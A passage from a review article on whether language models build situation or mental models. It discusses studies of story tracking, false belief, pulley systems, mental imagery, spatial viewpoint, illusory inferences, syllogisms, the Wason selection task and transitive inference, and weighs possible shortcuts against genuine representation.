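Smaller models also did worse on more complex stories, as people did. In OLMo 2, another open family, greater complexity lowered scores by 18 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 7 points at 13 billion. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, had nearly perfect scores at every level of complexity. The comparison with people favors the language models, though, because people seem to have answered from memory, while a language model has the whole story available as it answers.

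Scores depended heavily on the form of the question. Base versions of OLMo 2, which had been trained only to predict text, did no better than chance when they had to name the place. Instruction training raised these scores by as much as 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve results on the test that compared probabilities, where the smallest OLMo 2 model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. So a language model can give a wrong answer about a situation even when its probabilities favour the right one.

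Pythia and OLMo 2 had some code in their training data, so this study can't settle whether ordinary text alone is enough. It does show that some tests seem to require more training code or a larger model than others.

### Could a shortcut solve the stories?

To test whether language models were relying on familiar pairings, such as keys and drawers, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "rint" and "pothlard", and with unlikely things such as a squid, a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original, even though the models assigned the stories with invented words a probability at least a hundred million billion times lower. Familiar pairings of objects and places therefore can't explain the results.

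But a simpler shortcut is to name the last place mentioned with the object. This gives the right answer for Anna's postcard ("box") and for every other example that Drożdż and Heilbron print, at all five levels and for both kinds of question. When a character moves something, these stories give the old place before the new one or leave the old one out, and every time an object moves, a sentence names it.

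The check on recency doesn't rule this out, because the last place mentioned *with* an object can be anywhere in the text. The check would catch anyone who named the last place in the whole story, since that answer is wrong for Anna's scarf. In the two-option version, the wrong continuation in three of the eleven printed examples also names a place the story hasn't mentioned, so a preference for places already in the text would be enough to choose correctly.

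Such a shortcut is reasonable, since things tend to stay where people put them, but it requires no representation of the room. It would fail in a story where Anna empties the basket into the drawer. The things in the basket would move without being named, so a reader would need to know what the basket held to say where they were.

The boxes task is harder to solve with a shortcut because it asks what a box contains rather than where an object is. In these stories, the latest sentence about an object gives its location. But a box can hold several things or none, and its contents may have arrived at different times. In the example above, the last object mentioned with Box 3 is the shoe, but the box is empty. The last object mentioned with Box 2 is the bell, but the lamp from the first sentence is still there. The reader has to combine the original contents with every later addition and removal.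 This difference, along with the more natural wording that Drożdż and Heilbron emphasise, may explain part of the gap between Pythia's success with the stories and the failure of much larger models with the boxes.

### Places, people and beliefs

A fairer test would mention the places in different orders. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, did this with 192 passages from a false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. When David wants the wine, he should look in the garage. In a matching passage, he watches Marta move it, so he should look in the fridge. Every passage mentions each place twice, and the set balances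 which place comes first and which comes last, so always naming the last place would do no better than chance.

Rivière and colleagues wanted to know what language models learn first. The developers of Pythia and OLMo 2 have published copies saved at intervals during training, so researchers can give a model the same test at different stages. Besides asking about David's beliefs, Rivière and colleagues asked four questions about the facts: where the object was at the start, who had put it there, who had moved it, and where it was at the end.

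The researchers followed these questions most closely in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which had done best on beliefs. Its accuracy on both places generally rose earlier in training and reached a higher level than its accuracy on David's beliefs. This order is expected if a reader needs to track a scene before tracking what somebody believes about it. A fixed preference for one place can't explain the result, because the right answer is the garage at the start of the story and the fridge at the end.

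The Pythia results suggest the same conclusion, but only when different tests are compared. The larger Pythia models did well on the stories about tidying a room but scored at chance on the false-belief tests. They were also trained on far less text than the OLMo 2 model, about 300 billion tokens compared with 5 trillion.

The OLMo 2 model did less well on the questions about people. It was right about who had moved the wine but wrong about who had first put it in the garage. It favoured Marta in both cases throughout training. Rivière and colleagues checked that this didn't depend on the verbs, by asking both questions with "put". The correct answers about who moved the wine are weak evidence, since a model that always answers "Marta" would get that question right.

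The answers about beliefs also depended on the wording. Some passages end by saying what David thinks, and others by saying that he goes to get the wine. The table gives the OLMo 2 model's accuracy, averaged over its training.

| End of the passage | David did not see the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 78.1% |

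The word "thinks" made the model more likely to choose the old place, whether or not David was mistaken. At the end of training, the word had this effect even for Marta, who had moved the wine herself.

A consistent representation of the story would not allow this mistake. Human readers' situation models can have gaps too, but this mistake also casts doubt on the language model's correct answers. Rivière and colleagues point out that what David and Marta each believe depends on who did what. If the language model can't identify who put the wine in the garage, its correct answers about David may come from the word "thinks" rather than from the events.

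### How a pulley system works

Following a story about drawers takes hardly any knowledge of physics. Pulley systems are harder to understand because what they do depends on how all their parts fit together. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. An advantage of 2 halves the force but doubles the length of rope you have to pull. Psychologists have long used pulley systems to study how people imagine a machine working, one part after another.

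Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested language models on pulley systems in three studies. They mostly use "world model" to mean a representation of the particular system, which is closer to a situation model. The language models received code instead of pictures. The code was in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and specified where each rope, pulley and weight goes.

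In the first study, the four models had to estimate the mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5. The 810 diagrams also varied in ways that don't affect the answer, such as the height of the ceiling and the thickness of the rope, and included parts that belonged to no system. GPT-4o did best, with 26.1% correct, and the other three got between 23% and 24%. Choosing at random among the five values would give 20%.

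The estimates tended to rise with the true mechanical advantage, most clearly for GPT-4o, but the number of pulleys predicted them better than anything else. After Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and the other features of the diagrams, the true advantage had a clear positive effect only for GPT-4o. The models seem mostly to have counted pulleys. This shortcut makes some sense because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage, but it fails when an extra pulley only changes the direction of the rope.

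In the second study, the models compared a diagram of a working system with one that had the same parts scattered at random, and chose the one with the greater mechanical advantage. Counting parts could not help them because both diagrams had the same ones. The models were right 80.7% of the time, and their average F1 score was 0.8. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's choices that are correct with the share of correct options it finds.) But their explanations were often wrong. For one pair, GPT-4 wrote that it chose the working system because that system had more pulleys and a longer rope. Both diagrams had three pulleys, and rope length does not affect mechanical advantage.

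The models may have been responding only to how jumbled one of the diagrams looked. For the third study, Robertson and Wolff therefore arranged the broken systems so that everything looked properly connected, but pulling the rope had no effect on the weight. They tested only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whose average accuracy was 50.8%, with F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.38.

GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.3%, slightly better than chance, but it doesn't seem to have understood any of the pairs. Each pair appeared twice, once with the working system on the left and once with it on the right. A model that understood a pair should get it right both times, yet GPT-4o's success with one arrangement did not predict success with the other.

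Either an accurate situation model or correct rules about ropes and forces would be enough to determine that the rope in the third study doesn't lift the weight. The results therefore don't distinguish between the two accounts. Robertson and Wolff think the language models may have had rough representations. That is possible, but counting pulleys and detecting disorder would produce the same scores.

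The four models date from March 2023 to November 2024, and today's are much more capable, so the scores don't show the limit of what language models can do with machines. The design remains more useful than the scores because each study removes a cue that could explain success in the one before. Without the third study, 80.7% would have looked like fairly good evidence of understanding.

### Imagining shapes without pictures

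In an experiment that Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published in 1989, people imagined simple shapes, changed them step by step and said what the result looked like. For example, if a capital D is turned 90 degrees to the left, so that its flat side is at the bottom, and a J is attached to the middle of that side, the result looks like an umbrella. Many psychologists have thought that people can do this only by forming a mental picture and inspecting it.

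McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave the task to language models, which have no obvious way to store such a picture. They used the 12 original problems and wrote 48 new ones, which could not have been in any model's training data. A hundred people also did the task, following recorded instructions and without drawing. Many figures look like more than one thing (one could be balloons, flowers or an ice cream), so McCarty and Morales had 376 other people rate how well each answer fitted a drawing of the figure, and combined these ratings with their own.

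People scored 54.7% of the maximum rating, compared with 64.1% for OpenAI's o3 and 67.0% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini were about level with people, and most of the other models, including GPT-4.1, did significantly worse. These percentages are average ratings, not the share of objects named correctly. The best models could work through the steps in writing, and did better when they had more room for it, while people were not able to make a sketch.

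McCarty and Morales also asked some of the models to generate an image at each step and use it. No model improved, and o3's score fell by 8.8 percentage points. This is surprising if the task depends on pictures, although the generated images may have been inaccurate.

If a system can do the task without pictures, human success at it doesn't prove that people use pictures. Some earlier evidence for this comes from people with aphantasia, the 1% to 4% who say that they have no mental images. They do almost as well as everyone else on many imagery tasks, and they tend to report using words instead. But other people might still use pictures. As Anderson argued, either format could produce the same answers.

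McCarty and Morales suggest that the language models solved the problems by propositional reasoning, which means working with descriptions. But their results could also be explained by an alternative they discuss. Some researchers distinguish between imagining what an object looks like and imagining where things are, partly because some patients with brain damage who have lost conscious imagery can still reason about space. A language model might likewise represent where the D and the J are in relation to each other without having anything like an image of them.

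That would come close to a mental model in Johnson-Laird's sense. Mental models need not be pictures, so success without pictures is not evidence against them. Rules could also explain the success, such as the rule that a quarter turn to the left brings the left side of a shape to the bottom. Researchers would need to examine the networks to decide between the two explanations, but the companies that own the most successful models in this test have not released them for such study.

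### Seeing a room from another side

Failures are no easier to interpret than successes. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) tested language models on written descriptions of rooms, some based on photographs and some generated by a program. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They usually did well when the text stated the answer, but several did badly when they had to work out how a scene would look from another position. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 77.8% of the questions about stated facts but only 34.2% of those requiring a change of perspective, where guessing would give about 25%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models rely heavily on which words tend to occur together and do not build coherent internal representations of space.

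Their own results make this hard to accept as a general claim. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.3% of the perspective questions right, and they concede that it shows signs of spatial consistency.

Jiang and colleagues also report that models often did worse when a description fixed the whole layout than when it left some relations open. They infer that the models handle objects in pairs and can't combine everything into one map. Models did tend to do worse with complete descriptions on questions about how two objects are related. But the seven smaller models had higher overall accuracy with complete descriptions in eight of fourteen comparisons. The two conditions also have different right answers. When a description leaves relations open, the right answer is sometimes that nobody can tell, and a model that tends to say so might score higher for that reason.

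In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) found an even steeper drop. Their benchmark, MentalMap, describes computer-generated homes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of simple questions about objects, but only about a quarter of those about viewpoint and direction. Twelve of the thirteen models could answer the simple questions reasonably well, and whenever a model did, its viewpoint score was less than half its score on the simple questions.

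Pan and colleagues then gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. The speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. They averaged 41% on questions about events that change the scene, about the same as GPT-4o.

These people also failed the viewpoint questions, and it is hard to believe that they have no internal representation of space, so failing the questions does not show that a language model has none. The pilot was small, and the zero may partly reflect people giving up, because skipped questions counted as wrong. Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to the limits of working memory. That may be right for people but is less convincing for language models, which can go back to the description at any time.

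A reader can get a viewpoint question wrong by starting with the wrong layout or by making a mistake in turning the right one. Turning a scene in the mind is hard even for people who are looking at it. The question itself can also cause trouble. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% on one set of yes-or-no questions about viewpoint in English and almost none in most other languages, so much of its English score probably came from guessing. When Pan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason in writing, its viewpoint score rose from 10% to 43%. Any of these problems could cause a low score, but only a wrong or missing layout would support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion.

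The kinds of mistakes a language model makes can be more informative than the number. Jiang and colleagues describe a person lying on her back with her head to the north. Her left hand is on the east side, but language models often said west. West would be right if she were standing and facing north, which may be how "left" and "west" usually appear together in text. A model that carelessly rotated a correct layout should also sometimes answer north or south, so a consistent preference for west suggests a shortcut. An easy further test would be to have the person stand facing south. Her left hand would again be on the east side, but a model that merely pairs "left" with "west" should still answer west.

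## Logical errors and the influence of content

Sound methods of reasoning all lead to the same right answers, but they can fail in different ways. Someone who uses only valid rules may miss a step and wrongly decide that nothing follows, but they should never accept an invalid conclusion, because no valid rule leads to one. Someone who builds mental models may overlook a possibility and accept whatever holds in the rest. So if a theory predicts a particular wrong answer and most people give it, we learn more about their method than we would from a right answer.

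### Mary's ace and Sally's king

Illusory inferences are mistakes of this kind. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, give an example about a card game:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

Does it follow that Mary has an ace? They report that 60% of people say yes. The first statement leaves two possibilities open:

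```
1.  Mary has an ace      another player has a king
2.  John has a queen     another player has a jack
```

Most people seem to drop the second possibility because Sally's king fits the first, which leaves only the possibility in which Mary has an ace. But Sally can have a king in the second possibility too. If John has a queen, Bill has a jack, Sally has a king and Mary has no ace, both statements are true and the conclusion is false.

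Richardson and colleagues explain the mistake with the erotetic theory of reasoning, which Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas developed. ("Erotetic" means "about questions".) On this theory, a reasoner treats the two possibilities as candidate answers to a question and the next piece of information as a clue to which one is right. Keeping only the answer that best matches the clue saves effort, but it can eliminate a possibility too early. Reasoners can recover by asking themselves further questions, such as what else Sally might hold if John has the queen. Koralus has proved that a reasoner who asked enough of these questions would stop making such mistakes.

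According to both mental model theory and the erotetic theory, people represent separate possibilities and make errors when they neglect some of them, and the two theories predict many of the same errors. In the erotetic theory, however, a possibility is a list of statements, which may contain variables. The list doesn't have to mirror the parts of the situation, and the reasoner combines such lists by precisely defined operations. Johnson-Laird thinks many illusory inferences occur because people represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. According to the erotetic theory, they occur because people treat a statement as the answer to a question.

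Illusory inferences are therefore strong evidence against the view that people use only valid rules, and weaker evidence for mental models. A rule theorist could add an invalid rule, such as "from 'P and Q, or R and S' together with P, conclude Q". That rule would be arbitrary, because the only reason to add it is that people make this mistake. But the operations of the erotetic theory are rather like rules, and they predict the mistake without being arbitrary.

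### The same mistakes in language models

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, gave 61 reasoning problems to three OpenAI models. The rate of human-like mistakes rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. Richardson and colleagues then extended the test to 38 models from many companies. The strongest were systems from early 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

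They used software based on the erotetic theory to generate 383 new problems for which the theory predicts a wrong answer. To make it unlikely that a language model had seen the problems before, they set them in imaginary worlds. In one, an alchemist has learned two things:

- Either cosmic dust can transmute and vital mercury can bend time, or cosmic dust can grant immortality and vital mercury can affect spirits.
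- Cosmic dust can grant immortality.

The predicted mistake is to conclude that vital mercury can affect spirits. The models had to state what followed, and their instructions included a warning that perhaps nothing did.

For each model, Richardson and colleagues calculated the share of wrong answers that matched the theory's predictions. They compared this share with the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher scores tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predictions. The relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.360 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). It also appeared when they ranked 19 of the models by the computing power used to train them, with a correlation of 0.489.

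The share of a language model's errors that match predicted human illusions can rise simply because the model makes fewer errors of other kinds, so a higher share in better models does not by itself show that they are more prone to illusions. Suppose a model makes 20 predicted errors and 40 others, so that the predicted ones are a third of the total. If its successor makes the same 20 and only 20 others, the share rises to half, although the successor is more accurate and no more prone to illusions.

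That can't be the whole explanation here, because accuracy did not rise with capability. It averaged 40.6%, ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%, and had almost no correlation with the Arena score. But the proportion of all answers that were predicted mistakes did not rise significantly either. The finding is about the mix of errors, and Richardson and colleagues state that they make no claim about the mechanism behind it. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because an answer counted as correct if the premises implied it, so a model could score well by repeating a premise.

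Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises. On the erotetic theory, this should prevent many of the mistakes, because a reasoner who learns about Sally's king first has no alternatives to eliminate yet. Reversal turned 68% of GPT-4.5's predicted mistakes into correct answers, 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 20% of those made by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some of these answers might have changed if Richardson and colleagues had asked again with the premises in their original order, so the percentages may overstate the effect of order. People's answers to such problems also depend on the order of the premises.

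Still, a crude shortcut would produce both the mistakes and the effect of reversing the premises. On reaching the statement that cosmic dust can grant immortality, a language model could find the earlier occurrence of the same words and repeat what followed, which is that vital mercury can affect spirits. If the short premise comes first, those words have not appeared before, so there is nothing to repeat. When Richardson and colleagues read the answers, they found that models often fixated on repeated items and ignored the alternatives. Either premature elimination or the shortcut could explain this.

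### Syllogisms and a program that builds models

A syllogism has two premises, each of which relates two groups with "all", "some", "no" or "some … are not". Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 imply a conclusion about the two groups that don't appear in the same premise, and the other 37 imply none.

Some syllogisms mislead almost everyone. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, if there are any bakers. Only 3% of answers in one experiment gave this conclusion.

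Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, compared these human answers with those of four sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model. On the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best version of PaLM 2 about 75% of the time. The three of these syllogisms that most consistently misled people also misled the models. When one premise named artists and then bakers, and the other named bakers and then chemists, both people and models preferred conclusions that began with artists.

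To interpret the models' answers, Eisape and colleagues used mReasoner, a program in which Sangeet Khemlani and Johnson-Laird implemented the theory of mental models. Suppose that some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists. The program might represent three people, one on each line:

```
artist    baker    chemist
artist    baker
artist
```

One of the artists is a chemist, so the tentative conclusion is that some artists are chemists. If the program stops there, it is wrong. If it looks for a counterexample, it can split the first person into two:

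```
artist    baker
          baker    chemist
artist    baker
artist
```

Both premises still hold, but no artist is a chemist any more, so the program returns "nothing follows". Four settings control how many individuals it represents, how varied they are, how often it searches for counterexamples, and whether it rejects a conclusion or weakens it, for example from "all" to "some", when it finds one.

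Eisape and colleagues ran 1,296 versions of mReasoner with different settings, and 923 finished in time. A single dimension accounted for 77% of the variation among their answers, and it mainly reflected how often a version searched for counterexamples. Larger PaLM 2 models fell closer to the high-search end of this dimension, even in an analysis of wrong answers alone. Eisape and colleagues concluded that larger models reason more deliberatively.

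I​t is doubtful that the result shows this. The method gives any set of answers a position on that dimension, regardless of how the answers came about. Eisape and colleagues note that they did not try to fit rival theories, including Rips's rules and theories based on probability. PaLM 2 also almost never answered "nothing follows", even for the 37 syllogisms where that was correct. The comparison with mReasoner left these syllogisms out, but a reasoner who often looked for counterexamples should have found many of them there. (Eisape and colleagues could get the answer from PaLM 2 with a different form of question, so the problem may partly lie in the test.)

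A good fit to people's answers can prove little, because even a very small neural network can achieve one. *AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) trained a network with 635 parameters to predict what percentage of people choose each possible answer to a syllogism. The network has a limited "intuition" part and a larger "deliberation" part. On syllogisms not seen in training, the deliberation part's predictions correlated at 0.815 with people's answers, compared with about 0.80 for the best published mReasoner result.

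Anthony points out that the network in the study does not build models of artists and bakers or look for counterexamples. Human answers to syllogisms follow regular patterns, which a system can learn without using the procedure that produced them. The network's division into intuition and deliberation may not matter much either, since an ordinary network without it reached 0.71, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

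This doesn't make the two programs equally good explanations. Anthony's network learned from human answers to similar syllogisms, while mReasoner derives a conclusion from the premises and has only four adjustable settings. Their scores aren't directly comparable, because mReasoner was scored on the full set of syllogisms and the network on syllogisms held out of its training. But if a network that builds no explicit models can match human answers this well, a resemblance between PaLM 2's answers and mReasoner's is weak evidence that PaLM 2 builds such models.

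### When a believable conclusion doesn't follow

A content effect occurs when changing the subject matter of a reasoning problem, but not its logical form, changes the answer a reasoner gives. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, illustrate this with two arguments. In the first, all students read and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. In the second, all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Neither conclusion follows, but people are much more likely to accept the first.

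Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. Both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. On a much easier task, believability had no significant effect on accuracy. Given the premise that puddles are bigger than seas, for example, the task was to choose whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. Nearly everyone could follow the logic despite the absurd premise.

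Like Wason's results, content effects count against the view that people reason purely by applying rules with variables. If they did, they would reach the same verdict whether the argument was about essays or professors. A rule theorist can reply that people first use their knowledge to work out a sentence's logical form, as in the example about Brazil and Rio, and only then apply content-free rules. That reply is less convincing here, because replacing "write essays" with "are professors" hardly changes the argument's form.

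But content effects don't show that the reasoner uses situation models instead. Someone who reasons by placing objects in a layout can place A, B and C just as well as knives and plates. To explain content effects, a model theorist needs a further assumption, for example that people stop looking for counterexamples once they reach a conclusion they already believe. This would explain why people in the study paid more attention to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, a pattern that three of the five language models shared. A reasoner without situation models could also show content effects if it sometimes ignored the premises and judged only whether the conclusion was true. This shortcut works whenever logic and belief agree.

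Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways in which language models could have acquired the effect. The models might have learned to reproduce human mistakes in their training texts, or they might have learned to assign believable statements a higher probability, which improves next-word prediction because most statements in those texts are believable. Neither explanation requires the models to reason by any particular method.

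### Newer models and plain syllogisms

On simple syllogisms, the effect of belief has almost disappeared in some newer models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of which used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 100% right when logic and belief agreed and 99.2% when they conflicted. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6 also had gaps under two percentage points, while the small Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 46.9 points.

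The large gap is weaker evidence of the influence of content than it seems. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, so most of the syllogisms classed as having logic and belief in agreement were invalid, and most of those classed as having them in conflict were valid. The counts in the paper imply that a model that rejected every argument would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, a gap of 52 points with no influence from content. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16.2% of the valid arguments, so its gap probably reflects a tendency to reject arguments. The near-perfect scores of the best models don't have this problem, because a model with that tendency could not achieve them.

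*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that used a better-balanced set of 960 syllogisms, divided evenly among the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The scoring penalised wrong answers and differences due to content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the main task with a system that reduces each syllogism to its logical form, partly with the help of a language model, and then looks the form up in a list of the 24 valid ones. Believability cannot affect the lookup, but the list represents no situation and contains no rule that would extend to another kind of argument. A language model that shows no content effects on syllogisms might have learned something similar.

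Success on syllogisms does not show that language models are free of belief bias in general. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when new information makes an exception to it. Prior beliefs had a significant effect in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. For GPT-5.1, the bias was much stronger in problems about what is normally true than in problems about what members of a group inherit from it. Asking models to write out their steps does not reliably remove belief bias. In syllogism tests, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the steps often ended up justifying the believable answer.

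### Four cards

In the standard version of Wason's selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other, and people have to choose the cards that could show whether the rule is true. The right choice is D and 7, because a D without a 3 on its back, or a 7 with a D on its back, would break the rule. Turning over the 3 can't refute the rule. Yet most people choose D and many add the 3, and in one study even academic mathematicians were right less than half the time. People do better with everyday content. If the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, far more people correctly choose to check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

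Lampinen and colleagues found the same advantage for realistic rules in five language models, although in two of them it fell just short of statistical significance. The models made somewhat different mistakes from people, however. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3. Models did this less often and were more likely than people to choose a card to which the rule didn't apply, like F. This suggests that the underlying processes may differ, although part of the difference in errors depended on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers.

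*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer systems, including reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Half of the 160 problems were about obligations or prohibitions, such as a rule that a nurse must wear gloves if there is blood, and half were about arbitrary combinations of letters and numbers. All nine models did better on obligations and prohibitions. The table gives results for six of them, tested without worked examples.

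| Model | Obligations and prohibitions | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |

These are large differences for models that can solve much harder problems, but their cause isn't clear. Unlike the rule about letters, the nurse's rule is an obligation and makes sense. The task may differ too. One card can make a rule about cards false, but the nurse's rule still applies after a nurse breaks it, so the obvious task is to look for offenders. Any of these differences could help a language model, whether it imagines a hospital ward or applies a rule learned specifically for obligations. The specialised procedures that Cosmides and Tooby proposed would be neither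 mental models nor fully general rules.

Results from other tasks give little support to the idea that language models have a general advantage in reasoning about obligations. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared problems about what people must or may do with problems about what is certain or possible. Without worked examples, GPT-4o did better on obligations in syllogisms (78.3% against 62.9%) but worse in simpler inferences from a single premise (84.2% against 93.8%). The second comparison is not quite fair, because the simpler inferences about obligations included some well-known logical puzzles that had no counterpart in the other set.

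Abe and colleagues also used negation to look for a shortcut called matching, which means choosing the cards that the rule mentions. If a card with an odd number must *not* have an uppercase letter, the card with an uppercase letter could reveal a violation, and the rule mentions it. Someone who ignores the word "not" and picks the cards mentioned will be right by accident. In problems about obligations and prohibitions, gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could reveal a violation of the second half of the rule 92.5% of the time when the rule mentioned it, but only 47.5% of the time when it didn't, so some of its correct answers were probably due to matching. The other three reasoning models in the table chose this card every time.

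### Following the textbook too closely

Language models can also make the opposite mistake of giving too little weight to content. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) uses inferences that are valid in textbook logic but sound absurd. One starts from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. In a truth table, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the conclusion follows. Most people would reject the inference because arithmetic has nothing to do with the car.

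The reasoning models tested, which included gpt-oss-120b, accepted nearly all inferences of this kind. In a printed example with different content, a Qwen 3 reasoning model replaced the statements with the letters P and Q, mentioned truth tables and logical equivalence, and rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". The model seems to have based its answer on the form of the argument, as we'd expect if it used abstract rules. But a truth table is a way of checking possibilities, and the model could also have memorised from logic textbooks that this form is valid.

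The same gpt-oss-120b got 70% of Abe and colleagues' arbitrary card problems right, but 100% of those about obligations and prohibitions. The model can thus ignore content in one task and depend on it in another, so it is hard to describe as simply a user of abstract rules.

The instructions also affected the models' answers. When Ozeki and colleagues asked for strict formal logic, most models gave the textbook answer almost every time, including models without special training in reasoning. When they asked for the everyday interpretation, all the models shifted towards it, but the two gpt-oss models still gave the textbook answer about as often as the everyday one. (The researchers decided what counted as the everyday answer from the literature, without surveying people.) So some of these "errors" may only reflect which standard a model took the question to call for.

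## Comparing items in an order

Anyone who knows that Ada is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cleo can conclude that Ada is taller than Cleo. Psychologists call this transitive inference. It tests the two accounts against each other more directly than syllogisms or card problems do, because in a long order the questions that are hardest for someone reading positions off a layout should be easiest for someone chaining premises together.

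### A line and a chain

Suppose six premises, each about two neighbours, give the order of seven people by height:

```
tallest                                   shortest
Ada    Ben    Cleo    Dan    Eve    Finn    Gia
```

The symbolic distance between two people is the number of premises that separate them. It is 1 for Ben and Cleo and 4 for Ben and Finn.

Someone who remembers the whole line only has to compare two positions. If the remembered positions are a little blurred, it is easy to confuse Ben with Cleo but hard to confuse Ben with Finn. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, express this as a formula. They assume that the reasoner's estimate of the distance d contains a random error with standard deviation σ, and that the answer is right if the estimate has the right sign:

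P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 3, the value in their illustrations, accuracy is 63% at distance 1, 91% at distance 4 and 98% at distance 6. This improvement with distance is the symbolic distance effect.

Someone who knows only the premises can chain them. Ben is taller than Cleo and Cleo is taller than Dan, so Ben is taller than Dan. Dan is taller than Eve, so Ben is taller than Eve, and one more inference reaches Finn. Comparing neighbours takes no inference, while comparing Ben with Finn takes three, and each inference takes time and can go wrong. Suppose a reasoner can use between one and five premises before guessing, with each limit equally likely. If the reasoner goes straight from one person to the other, it would be right 90% of the time at distance 2 and 60% at distance 5. Performance gets worse with distance,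 which is called the reverse distance effect. Russin and colleagues let the reasoner start in a random direction, which makes the decline less steep.

Experiments have mostly found the usual effect. In the classic design, which goes back to Bryant and Trabasso's 1971 study of children, people learn the comparisons between neighbouring items and later answer questions about the other pairs. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) takes the results as evidence that people and animals use a mental number line rather than chaining premises.

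The ordinary effect also appeared early in language models, at least for facts learned in training. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 was more confident about which of two animals or two numbers was larger when the difference in size was greater. The effect was absent for letters of the alphabet and reversed for months. None of these questions included premises, so they test stored knowledge and not reasoning from a description.

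### Familiar orders and new ones

Russin and colleagues suspected that people use both methods, depending on whether they already know the order. They call reading off stored positions the "geometric" strategy and chaining premises the "algebraic" one.

Forty adults learned the order of seven pictures of objects, supposedly ranked by how much aliens liked them. In each of 100 training trials, they chose between two neighbouring pictures and found out whether they were right. Most of the time they could also see clues, each showing which of two pictures the aliens preferred. They were then tested on the familiar pictures while gray boxes covered the clues. In a second test, they compared pictures from new orders with all the clues in view.

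With the familiar pictures, accuracy rose with distance, and people took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds whichever pair they saw. With the new ones, accuracy fell with distance, and the time rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair. Only 22 of the 40 people showed both accuracy effects, but 39 took longer over distant pairs in the new orders.

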